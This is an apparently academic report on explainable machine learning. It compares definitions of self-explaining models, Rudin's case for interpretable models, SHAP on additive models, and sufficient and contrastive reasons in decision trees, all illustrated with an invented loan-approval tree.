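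Linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers also fit the definition, and so does the loan tree. Its five leaves can be defined as five concepts, each equal to 1 if the applicant ends up at that leaf and 0 otherwise. If the "approve" leaves have a weight of 1 and the "refuse" leaves a weight of −1, and *g* adds up the products of concepts and weights, the sum is the tree's decision. The refused applicant's explanation is that the concept "debt high, employment short" is present and has a weight of −1, which is equivalent to her path through the tree. The loan tree is therefore self-explaining by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formula, but not according to Schwalbe and Finzel, who look for an additional output.

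The model even satisfies the stability condition, because its weights never change. Yet two applicants whose debts differ by one pound, on either side of the threshold for "high", get different paths and perhaps different decisions. The condition allows this because it limits how fast the weights can change relative to the concepts, and here the concepts change abruptly at the threshold.

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) argues that neural networks trained on complex real-world data are inherently hard to interpret. He therefore proposes that each network give a human-understandable explanation of every decision, with separate confidence levels for the decision and the explanation. NIST, by contrast, considers a model self-explainable because people can read the model itself.

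Elton adds that the explanation must be related to the decision and proposes checking this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This check would detect an unrelated explanation, but it would not show that the explanation describes how the network reached the decision, since two outputs can vary together without either describing the other.

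An explanation that a model outputs alongside its prediction may play no part in calculating that prediction. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's networks, the weights that make up the explanation also produce the prediction. Schwalbe and Finzel's category also includes a system by Hendricks and colleagues (2016), which trains a text generator alongside an image classifier. The generator receives the classifier's intermediate features and its prediction, and training favours sentences that distinguish one class from another. A sentence can distinguish classes well while mentioning a feature that had little influence on the classifier.

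### A system that explains its behaviour at runtime

In June 2026, Beyer and colleagues proposed a definition for whole systems instead of models. Their work is part of a project on an autonomous ferry, which helps explain this choice. A ferry acts continuously, its passengers have no time to read a model, and most of its actions need no explanation, so the system needs a way to determine when to explain and what to tell passengers.

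They searched four digital libraries for papers on self-explaining, self-interpreting, self-diagnosing or self-reflecting systems and found 507 records. Titles and abstracts reduced these to 154 papers, and full readings to 105. Only 56 of the 105 contained even an implicit definition of explainability. From these they derived three definitions:

- An explanation of a model covers its capabilities and its limitations.
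- An explanation of behaviour covers the important features that led to the behaviour, at least one reason for it, and the steps that shaped it.
- Self-explainability is the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime.

"Runtime" explanations include those given during the behaviour, shortly afterwards, or in a later investigation of a failure, so a letter that reaches the applicant a few days after the decision would qualify.

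By these definitions, Beyer and colleagues count only 24 of the 105 studies as self-explainable, and they say they were somewhat flexible in including even those. They exclude everything based on LIME or SHAP because a ranking of features by importance is not yet an explanation. A heatmap on a medical scan has the same problem, since a doctor still has to connect the highlighted pixels to the diagnosis. They regard most surrogates as interpretable only, because the content still has to be tailored and communicated to an audience, and they exclude bare decision trees for much the same reason.

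Some of the excluded studies call their models self-explaining. Dai and Wang's graph network and a "self-explaining neural network" by Kumar and colleagues (2022), which predicts deaths in intensive care, are among the 105 studies but not among the 24. The review also excludes a study of ExpliClas, a program that builds explanations for a type of decision tree. This exclusion is surprising because the review accepts other trees with added explanations.

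Beyer and colleagues also propose six levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy used for vehicles and other machines. Each level includes the abilities of the ones below it. The loan examples here are invented:

- Level 0, no explainability: the lender's program returns "refuse" and nothing else.
- Level 1, "SX-ready" (SX stands for self-explainability): an explanation exists, and someone can access it at runtime.
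- Level 2, self-explainability: the system recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it without being asked.
- Level 3, target-specific: the applicant gets a short letter and the auditor gets the full path.
- Level 4, adaptable: the applicant can ask follow-up questions, or the system learns what she finds useful.
- Level 5, full self-explainability: the system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group.

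No working system in the review is above Level 2. Eleven of the 24 studies are conceptual, and their levels are only goals. Of the other 13, eight are at Level 1 and five at Level 2. Only one design, the MAB-EX framework, is intended to reach Level 4, and its prototype falls well short of that.

The levels are also stricter than the definition, which requires only that a system generate and output explanations at runtime. A program that prints a reason with each decision meets the definition, but the review puts such programs at Level 1 and reserves the term "self-explainability" for Level 2. By this scale, the review found five working self-explainable systems rather than 24.

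The order of the levels suits a ferry better than a decision tree. Hypothetical questions come last, at Level 5, but they are among the easiest to answer from the loan tree. A reader can change "employment short" to "employment long", follow the other branch, and see that the applicant would also need a sufficient income. The tree alone therefore supports part of Level 5 without meeting Level 2.

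### Five cases compared

The table applies the three approaches to the loan tree and four other cases. The verdicts in the second column are based on NIST's 2021 account of self-interpretable models, and those in the last column are based on the 2026 review.

| Case | Is the model the explanation? | Does an explanation come with each prediction? | Does the system explain its behaviour at runtime? |
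|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loan tree | Yes | Yes by the formula, no if it takes an additional output | No |
| Loan tree with generated text | Yes, even without the text | Yes | Yes, at Level 1 or 2 |
| Self-explaining neural network | Only the final weighted combination | Yes | Probably not |
| Surrogate for an opaque model | No, because it doesn't make the decision | No | No, only interpretable |
| Language model that states its reasons | No | Yes as an additional output, no by the formula | Yes, at Level 1 |

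It is debatable whether the self-explaining network meets the review's definition. Its list of concepts and weights resembles the importance rankings that the review rejects. But the list also determines the prediction, so one could argue that it shows the steps as well as the features.

In one of the review's 24 studies, Rashid and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to classify web addresses as harmless or phishing attempts and to justify each decision within forty words. The review counts this justification as an explanation. NIST would also ask whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

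### What the bare tree lacks

The review's least convincing verdict is that the bare loan tree fails while the tree with generated text passes. Beyer and colleagues require features, a reason and steps, and offer the pattern "the observed behaviour A occurred because of B, C, and D". The refused applicant's path through the bare tree fits this pattern. The features are her high debt and short employment, the steps are the two tests and the leaf, and the reason is the rule that this combination leads to refusal. The rule doesn't explain why short employment should count against her, but neither does a generated sentence that restates the path.

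If the content is there, the tree must lack something else. It may lack an intended audience, since, according to the review, explanations must suit a target group. But adapting to different groups is required only at Level 3, and a lender could draw the tree in plain language for applicants.

Another possible reason to require a separate component is that the tree doesn't deliver its explanation. When it runs, it outputs "refuse" and not the path. However, Level 1 only requires that an explanation exists and that someone can access it at runtime, which is close to NIST's condition that a system contain accessible evidence. The review's text describes Level 1 as covering systems from which explanations "could be derived in principle". The loan tree fits that description without any additions, yet Beyer and colleagues accept trees as "SX-ready" only when they have a dedicated explanatory component.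 Their selection of studies therefore contradicts the description of Level 1 for trees without that component.

The tree clearly lacks autonomy, because nothing in it picks out the applicant's path and sends it to her. This gap is real but small, since the lender could close it without any information about the applicant beyond what the tree already contains. The lender could add an instruction that, whenever the decision is "refuse", the program inserts the tests on the path into a standard letter and posts it. The program would then detect behaviour that needs explaining and explain it unprompted, which is Level 2, the highest level reached by any working system in the review.

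The letter-writing program would be separate from the tree, so one could question whether the tree is explaining itself. Beyer and colleagues accept an external component and treat it as part of an extended overall system. One of their Level 2 examples is a smart home in which small components attached to different devices report to a central one, called Spotlight, which composes the explanation. By the same reasoning, the lender's program and the tree together are a self-explainable system, although the tree alone is not.

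This makes "self" depend on where someone draws the boundary of the system. If any explainer counts as part of the system, a clerk who reads the tree and writes to applicants would make the lender's office self-explainable. Beyer and colleagues are concerned with technical systems and would presumably exclude the clerk. "Self" then means that no human has to do the explaining, so a self-explainable system can include a separate explanation component, and a bare tree needs one to qualify.

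A definition this broad also includes explainers that use little information about the model. The review objects to LIME because it returns only a ranking, not because it works from outside the model, and states that a self-explainable system need not open the black box. A neural network with an external program that wrote fluent reasons and steps for each decision could therefore qualify. The review lists faithfulness among the measures researchers use to evaluate explanations, but doesn't include it in the definition. NIST has a separate principle for it, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test for it. Without a faithfulness requirement, a network can count as self-explainable even if its explanations misstate how it reached its decisions, while a loan decision tree that anyone can check does not.

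## The argument that an interpretable model is its own explanation

The best-known argument against separate explanations is based on faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that interpretable models "provide their own explanations", and that these are faithful to what the models compute. She was arguing against a common practice in high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole, where an organisation uses a black box and somebody then fits a second model to explain it. She uses "black box" to mean a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for people to comprehend, and "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works.

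Her argument runs roughly as follows:

- An explanation is no good unless it is faithful to the model.
- A separate explanatory model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.
- An interpretable model shows what it actually computes.

Rudin concludes that people should replace black boxes with interpretable models wherever they can. By the same reasoning, using a second model to explain an already interpretable one would risk introducing errors without adding any accurate information.

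If a second model, built to explain the first, agrees with it on 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Even close agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because the second model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

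### Partial explanations can be true

Rudin is right that a complete copy makes the original redundant. The loan tree approves an applicant exactly when she has sufficient income and does not have both high debt and short employment. That sentence covers every case, so the lender could use it instead of the tree. An applicant might still want the sentence, since some people find sentences easier to follow than diagrams. Anyone can confirm that the sentence and the tree agree by checking all eight combinations of answers.

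Most explanations, though, cover only part of a model's behavior. The statement "The lender refuses anyone with high debt and short employment" is true even though it does not cover people with low debt. Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" therefore applies to simplified imitations of a whole model, not to every statement derived from the model.

She herself accepts partial explanations when the model is interpretable. In an appendix she describes a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. Writing out the whole model might take several pages, but the lender could show a client one rule that applies to them, such as having a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. A person or program has to find that rule, and choose between rules if several apply. A program that did this would be an explanation component.

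Sokol and Vogt build on this remark. They argue that the usual contrast between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations confuses when an explanation is produced with where its information comes from. An endogenous explanation comes from the model itself and uses the model's own features. An exogenous one comes from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or from a different representation of the data. The comparison of neighbouring leaves in a huge tree, described earlier, is endogenous even though a program makes it long after training. Sokol and Vogt hold that endogenous explanations are guaranteed to be truthful.

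The guarantee assumes that the program works correctly, so Rudin's point about having two things to troubleshoot still has some force. But it is much weaker here, because anyone can check the program's output against the tree. If the program reports that longer employment and a sufficient income would get the applicant her loan, they can run the changed case through the tree. Her argument is strong against surrogates, which can disagree with their models even when neither has a bug, but poor against programs that extract facts from a tree.

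An explanation can be true without anyone looking inside the model. Sokol and Vogt give the example of individual conditional expectation, which varies one feature of a single case and plots the model's response. Every point on the plot is a real output of the model. A counterfactual explanation of a black box can also be true in this way, once someone has run the changed case through the model to check it.

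Rudin's main objection to counterfactuals is that the lender doesn't know which change would be easier for the applicant. She might get the loan either by reducing her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. This is a good objection, and it applies just as much to counterfactuals from a readable tree. It is a reason to show her the tree, or let her ask further questions, rather than send her a single answer.

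Recent restatements of the argument vary in strength. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, David Zapata Gonzalez keeps the strong version, in which interpretable models need no additional tools to make their outputs comprehensible, but concedes that the outputs can be difficult to interpret when variables interact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that post-hoc methods can succeed but guarantee nothing, because ordinary training does not tie readable variables to the prediction. That is enough reason to prefer an interpretable model to a black box, but it does not rule out extracting explanations from the interpretable model.

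### When a model's parts already are the explanation

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) provides the best formal support for Rudin's view. It shows that for one class of interpretable models, the post-hoc method SHAP simply returns the model's own parts.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 9 points. Half of all applicants have high debt, half have short employment, and neither makes the other more likely. The lender is choosing between two invented scorecards:

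| Applicant | Additive scorecard | Interaction scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 14 | 10 |
| High debt only | 8 | 10 |
| Short employment only | 8 | 10 |
| Both problems | 2 | 2 |

The additive scorecard starts at 14 and takes off 6 points for each problem. The interaction scorecard starts at 10 and takes off 8 points only if an applicant has both. The average score is 8 on either card, and an applicant with both problems scores 2, which is 6 below average.

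SHAP divides those 6 points by revealing her features one at a time, recording how the expected score changes, and averaging over every order in which the features could appear. On the additive scorecard, her high debt lowers the expected score by 3 whether it comes first (from 8 to 5) or second (from 5 to 2). That 3 is her 6-point debt penalty minus the average applicant's 3-point penalty, the same calculation described earlier for linear regression.

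Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the same holds for additive models with any number of features and curves of any shape:

*Φ*ᵢ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *Φ*ᵢ is the Shapley value of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is that feature's curve, shifted to average zero. The result holds even for correlated features with the "interventional" version of SHAP, which fills in the unrevealed features independently of the revealed ones. The researchers also trained an additive model on travel data and applied the standard SHAP software to the model. The SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve.

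On the interaction scorecard, her high debt lowers the expected score by 2 if it is considered first (from 8 to 6) and by 4 if it is considered second (from 6 to 2). The average is 3, and it is the same for her employment. So she gets identical Shapley values from the two scorecards, even though on the additive scorecard she has to fix both problems to get the loan, while on the interaction scorecard fixing either one would raise her score to 10.

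In general, SHAP splits each interaction evenly among the features involved. For two features,

*Φ*₁ = *f*₁ + ½*f*₁₂

where *f*₁₂ is the part of the score that belongs to the combination. On the interaction scorecard, debt alone accounts for −2 and the combination for another −2, which gives −3. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model contains interactions.

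For an additive model without interactions, SHAP adds only a comparison with the average. The loan tree does have an interaction, because employment matters only when debt is high. But an interaction doesn't necessarily make a model hard to read. The rule "Take off 8 points if she has both problems" is as clear as anything on the additive scorecard, and gives the applicant more information than her Shapley values do. The interaction does mean that a list with one number per feature no longer matches the model. This supports Rudin's preference for the model itself over an attached SHAP chart, at least when the model is this small.

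In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) ask how much someone who receives an explanation of one prediction learns about the model's other predictions. The recipient starts with every function she considers possible. She rules out those that would have given a different prediction, then those that would have given a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces the patterns of predictions possible on other cases. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, and informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow.

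Their definition implies that no explanation can be informative to an applicant who already has the loan tree, because the tree leaves only one possible function. This is an exact version of the claim that explaining an interpretable model adds no truth. However, it assumes that anyone who has a model already knows everything that follows from it, which is nearly right for a tree with a handful of tests but plainly wrong for one with a million.

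### Whether faithfulness is necessary, and whether it is enough

Some writers deny that an explanation has to be faithful. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argues that a bank with a black box can give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the data, even if it was not the reason for the decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, reply with the story of a man whose date tells him she is turning him down because he is under six feet tall. A month later he finds her in a serious relationship with someone who is 5′8″. Height may be an acceptable reason for rejecting a date, but he wanted to know her actual reason. The reply is convincing for loans too, since an applicant who corrects something that played no part in the decision may be refused again.

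Work on idealisation in the philosophy of science poses a subtler challenge. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) summarises the view that a deliberate falsehood can be valuable if it reveals something otherwise hard to see. The rule "income must exceed debt" was such an idealisation of the staircase-shaped tree described earlier. It would help most applicants understand the lender's policy but mislead a few whose income and debt are nearly equal. So faithfulness isn't always necessary for understanding, but an applicant who wants to contest a decision or act on it needs the rule the lender actually applied.

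Faithfulness is not sufficient either. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) notes that an explanation can be faithful but unreadable. The linear model trained on embeddings had this problem. A faithful explanation can also be poor even when it uses familiar words, and the clearest example comes from a later paper that Rudin co-wrote.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers lenders who want to use an interpretable model but keep it secret from rivals, who could rebuild it from the explanations. The paper's program, Faithful Defense, takes the rule that led to a refusal and adds other conditions that the applicant meets, so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible. If the rule is "income below $5,000", the explanation might read "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under".

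They count this as faithful because the lender would refuse everyone who fits the description and could have split the rule by age without changing any decision. Two of the three versions of the program even add random conditions if there is room.

The applicant gets a true statement that wrongly suggests her age mattered. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but she still wouldn't learn that some of the stated conditions were irrelevant to the decision. If she had the model, she could see that the rule doesn't mention age. The program is an explanation component attached to an interpretable model, so Rudin evidently accepts that such models can need one. If the lender keeps the model secret, it needs some way to select what to reveal.

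Faithfulness also concerns only the model. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not establish how the modelled phenomenon works, because neither property depends on the phenomenon's internal structure. They are writing about opaque scientific models, but the point also applies to the loan tree. A perfect reading of the tree shows that short employment counts against some applicants, but it does not show that short employment causes people to default.

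A faithful reading also doesn't show why the lender uses this tree and not another. Rudin suspects that many datasets allow a large number of almost equally accurate models, known as a Rashomon set, and that at least one of them is usually interpretable. But if many trees are about equally accurate, some would probably have approved the refused applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes from this problem that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage because an expert can pick the most interpretable tree, but whether this benefits the applicant depends on whose interests the expert serves.

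### When the explainer has something to gain

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own model want to know what is wrong with it, while a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation the customer can't contest.

With a black box, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, all of which affect the explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. They argue that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for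 a decision, so an outside examiner can't show that the bank picked the wrong explanation.

Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They compare the methods to a clerk who doesn't know why a judge denied someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that lacking one was the reason. The harm is practical as well as moral. In their hypothetical law school, a linear approximation of a neural network implies that an applicant with an admission test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4.

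They also treat giving different applicants different explanations as a sign of insincerity. That part of the argument fails, because a decision tree gives different applicants different paths, all of them true. The real problem in the law school is that the rule given to one applicant yields the wrong decision for another, which can't happen with rules correctly extracted from a single tree.

Someone explaining a disclosed model's decision still chooses which reasons to give, but that choice matters less. The refused loan applicant needs a sufficient income and either lower debt or longer employment to be approved. A lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans might mention only the debt, but if she has the decision tree, she can find the other option herself.

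The lender can still make self-serving choices earlier, when it selects the data, the features and one tree from many. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that there is still considerable room for manipulation even when code and data are open. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than black boxes, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this. The padded explanations of Zhong and colleagues suggest that any such advantage depends heavily on disclosure. Once a lender publishes its tree, a consumer group or regulator can use its own program to extract explanations from the tree, so applicants no longer have to rely on the lender's account.

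## Whether the path through a decision tree answers "why?"

People who call a decision tree its own explanation usually mean that the path explains the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) challenged this view in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) extended the argument to rule lists and concluded that interpretable models "must be explained".

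They argue that someone who asks why a model made a prediction should get a set of facts that guarantees the prediction and includes nothing unnecessary. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find such a set by inspecting the model, without a computer. A path through a decision tree always guarantees its prediction but often includes unnecessary tests. They doubt that most people could identify these tests, so they conclude that a program should do it. In this report's terms, they want an explanation component that extracts facts from the tree, and they see no need for a surrogate.

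### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Let *κ* be the function a model computes, let *v* be a case with feature values *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, and let *c* = *κ*(*v*) be its prediction. A set of features *X* is sufficient if

for every possible case *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, then *κ*(*x*) = *c*

A sufficient reason, as before, is a sufficient set with no unnecessary features. It answers the question "Why this prediction?"

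A contrastive explanation answers "Why not a different one?" It is a set of features *Y* for which

there is a possible case *x* with *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* outside *Y*, and *κ*(*x*) ≠ *c*

and, again, no feature in *Y* is unnecessary. "Possible" covers every combination of values, including some that no real applicant has, so the guarantee can be stricter than anyone needs. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give one method that lets a user rule out impossible combinations in advance.

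The loan tree refuses anyone whose income is insufficient, and anyone who has both high debt and short employment. The refused applicant meets both conditions, so her refusal has two sufficient reasons, {income} and {debt, employment}. Its two contrastive explanations, {debt, income} and {employment, income}, are the two routes to approval already described.

A program that has a complete list of either the sufficient reasons or the contrastive explanations can work out the other. Guaranteeing the refusal requires fixing at least one feature from every set of changes that could overturn it. Fixing income is enough, because income appears in both of her contrastive explanations. Without income, both debt from the first set and employment from the second have to be fixed. In general, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, meaning the sets that share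 a feature with each of them and would stop doing so if any feature were removed. The contrastive explanations are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

### The reason missing from the applicant's path

The applicant's path is "debt high, employment short". This is one of the sufficient reasons for her refusal and has no redundant conditions, so it passes the test that Izza and colleagues set. But it is a poor guide to what she should do. If she clears her debt and reapplies, she will take the other branch, reach the income test and be refused again. She can't foresee this from her path, because it doesn't include the income test.

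The lender could also draw the tree differently:

```
Is income sufficient?
|-- No:  refuse
|-- Yes: Is debt high?
         |-- No:  approve
         |-- Yes: Is employment short?
                  |-- Yes: refuse
                  |-- No:  approve
```

This tree makes the same decision as the original for all eight kinds of applicant, and has one fewer leaf. But the applicant's path is now "income insufficient", which is her other sufficient reason. If the path is the explanation, the lender has changed the explanation of her refusal without changing its policy.

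Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, call two such trees predictively equivalent. McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, deal with the problem by rewriting a tree as a short list of alternatives, each a combination of conditions. For refusals, the loan tree becomes "income insufficient, or debt high and employment short", whichever way the lender drew it. They accept any alternative that the case satisfies as an explanation of the prediction. The explanation therefore no longer depends on how the tree was drawn, but the applicant satisfies both alternatives, and the method doesn't determine which one she is given. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the rewriting can take exponential time, and give faster algorithms for the same tasks.

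### Extracting a reason, and choosing which

A program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction, and if they don't, it puts the feature back. This check is easy for a decision tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes it as fixing the values of the remaining features, discarding the branches they rule out, and checking whether all the leaves that are left give the same prediction.

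The result depends on the order in which the program tries the features:

| Order tried | First | Second | Third | Reason returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, employment, income | Remove debt | Remove employment | Keep income | {income} |
| Income, debt, employment | Remove income | Keep debt | Keep employment | {debt, employment} |

Both answers are correct, and the tree gives no basis for preferring either order. Unless the program reports both reasons, the programmer chooses which one the applicant gets, perhaps without realising it.

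Izza and colleagues recommend a version of the algorithm that starts with only the features on the path, so for this applicant it can never return income. They argue that a reason from elsewhere in the tree "offers little insight" into why the cases on a given path get their prediction. That makes sense if the aim is to describe the path. But they restrict contrastive explanations in the same way, and for her path the restricted sets are {debt} and {employment}. They acknowledge that such sets may be only parts of full contrastive explanations. An applicant who took either set as advice and changed only that feature would be refused again.

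Asking for the shortest reason doesn't always produce a single answer. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's 2025 paper includes a tree with seven yes-or-no features and a case that has eight sufficient reasons, each with four features. The construction extends to trees with 2*r* + 1 features and 6*r* + 3 nodes, where one case has at least 2^*r* reasons. With *r* = 10, the tree has 63 nodes and a single prediction has at least 1,024 reasons. No recipient wants all of them, so a program that returns one has to choose which.

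### How much of a path is unnecessary

Three of the loan tree's five paths are redundant, meaning they contain at least one unnecessary test, though the refused applicant's path is not one of them. For example, someone with low debt and insufficient income gets the path "debt low, income insufficient", but insufficient income alone guarantees refusal. In the redrawn version, two of the four paths are redundant.

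No drawing of this tree can avoid redundancy completely. Every refusal path would have to be exactly "income insufficient" or exactly "debt high, employment short", and the tree would need both because each covers applicants that the other misses. But the refused applicant fits both descriptions, and a case can follow only one path. Izza and colleagues prove that, in general, a tree is free of redundancy only if irreducible reasons that never overlap can describe everything it does. They argue that few trees in practice will meet this condition.

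Their best-known example is a tree for judging tic-tac-toe boards. It came from OSDT, a program Rudin co-wrote that searches for accurate trees with few leaves. The tree uses five features, each recording whether player X holds a certain square. In one case, X holds the top-right and bottom-right corners but not the centre or the other two corners. The path tests all five squares, but the two corners X holds are enough for the prediction, which stays the same for all eight combinations of the other three squares. The tests on those three squares are there to sort other boards.

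Izza and colleagues then measured redundancy in trees trained on 67 public datasets. They used IAI, a program designed to produce interpretable trees, and an older program called ITI. They limited IAI's trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary feature. They also checked two dozen example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had a redundant path. The examples weren't a random sample, and several have only three paths.

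The 2023 paper measures an explanation's redundancy as the share of features that a program can remove from what a person would read off the model. This share varies widely between datasets. On the worst ones, the average reached about 50% for decision lists trained with a program called CN2, about 60% for IAI's trees, and higher still for ITI's trees. On many datasets, though, at least some explanations had no redundancy.

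Removing a large percentage of the tests on a short path also saves little reading. In a tree of depth six, removing half the tests saves the reader at most three. The savings matter more in deep trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease whose longest paths have 19 tests, and found that at least 10 of the 19 were unnecessary on one path that leads to a diagnosis. They analysed the path by hand because they couldn't get the tree in a form a computer could analyse. ITI produced even longer paths on a thyroid dataset, where one path of 40 tests could be reduced to reasons with five or six features. Some of that reduction comes from merging repeated tests of the same feature.

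Removing unnecessary tests can also expose a fault in the model. In the extended abstract of *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2023), Izza and colleagues examine a published tree for recognising the most severe form of meningitis. One path to that diagnosis tests the patient's age, three symptoms and a variable called "zone". The symptom tests are unnecessary because the tree gives the diagnosis to every patient over five in zone 0, whether or not they have any symptoms. A doctor might have been suspicious of the original path, since it leads to a severe diagnosis for someone without a rash or a stiff neck, but she couldn't tell from the path alone that the symptoms made no difference.

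### Rule lists and worst cases

The rule that fires in a decision list may not even guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this list, with six yes-or-no features:

```
1. If x1 and x3:                  predict 1
2. Else if x2 and x4 and x6:      predict 0
3. Else if not x1 and x3:         predict 1
4. Else if x4 and x6:             predict 0
5. Else if not x1 and not x3:     predict 1
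6. Else if x6:                    predict 0
7. Otherwise:                     predict 1
```

When *x*₂, *x*₄ and *x*₆ are true and the rest are false, rule 2 fires and predicts 0. Its three conditions aren't sufficient for that prediction, because if *x*₁ and *x*₃ were also true, rule 1 would fire first and predict 1. A correct reason is that *x*₄ and *x*₆ are true and *x*₃, which is not in rule 2, is false. Rule 2's other condition, *x*₂, isn't needed.

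The paper gives this as the answer, but there is a second irreducible reason with four features: *x*₁ false, and *x*₂, *x*₄ and *x*₆ true. It also wrongly states that the final rule fires and predicts 0 when all six features are false; rule 5 fires and predicts 1. In a later example, it gives a reason with two features, although one is enough for the list as printed. Some of these errors may be misprints, but mistakes by experts on lists of seven or eight rules tend to support the paper's point that rule lists are hard to analyse by hand.

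They also prove that "why not?" can be hard to answer for a decision list. Even deciding whether any change to the features would alter the prediction is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every instance as the lists get longer. The proof turns a logical formula into a decision list. Each of the early rules checks one clause of the formula and predicts 0 if the case violates it, so only a case that satisfies every clause reaches the rule that predicts 1. Finding a change that flips the prediction is then as hard as finding a way to make the formula true.

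Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's inference that people can't be expected to answer such questions is too strong for lists short enough to print on a page. The theorem is about what happens as lists grow, and six yes-or-no features allow only 64 cases. The questions are also manageable for software in practice, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's program checked each explanation for redundancy in a small fraction of a second.

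Explanations are easier to compute for decision trees. A program can find one sufficient reason in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. It can also list every contrastive explanation in polynomial time, because each path to a different prediction supplies at most one. Removing the redundancy from all the paths of an IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

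Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for trees. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) draws the same distinction between irreducible and shortest reasons for linear models that can decline to make a prediction. An irreducible reason has no redundant features, but finding the shortest reason generally requires searching among all the irreducible ones. *ExplAIner* (2026) proves that no formula in FOIL, a logical language for querying models, picks out the smallest reasons in every decision tree. The proof compares two trees, each with a case that has exactly two sufficient reasons. In one tree the two reasons are equally long, and in the other one is longer by one feature. A formula that picked out the smallest reasons would have to distinguish these cases, but for any given formula there are trees large enough that it can't.

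A reason can be shorter if it only has to make the decision likely, not guarantee it. If all combinations of the loan tree's features are equally likely, 75% of applicants with short employment are refused, so "short employment" could be the whole reason for someone who accepts 75%. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that these reasons are harder to find than ones that guarantee the decision. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest such reason for every tree, or even one with no unnecessary features.

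The deletion algorithm, which removes one feature at a time, fails here because adding a fact can weaken a probabilistic reason. The loan tree refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant, or 62.5%, but only half of those with low debt. So for a refused applicant with low debt, including the fact that her debt is low reduces the probability of refusal from 62.5% to 50%.

### When the path is the better answer

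Some people need to know a model's internal details, although *No silver bullet* assumes that these are "in general of no interest" to the people who use its predictions. An auditor checking whether the lender's program followed its own procedure needs to see the tests it actually ran, in order, including those that made no difference. The applicant may need them too. Suppose the lender has recorded the wrong start date for her job. A letter that gives "insufficient income" as the reason would be accurate about the tree, but it wouldn't tell her that the lender had used her employment record, so she wouldn't know to correct it.

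It is also odd to give her income as the reason when the program never looked at it. The rejected date in Babic and Cohen's example wanted the actual reason, and on the original tree the path is the better candidate. On the redrawn tree, the actual reason would be her income. How the tree is drawn should affect the answer to what the program did, but not the answer to what would get her the loan. For the second question, the contrastive explanations are better than either path.

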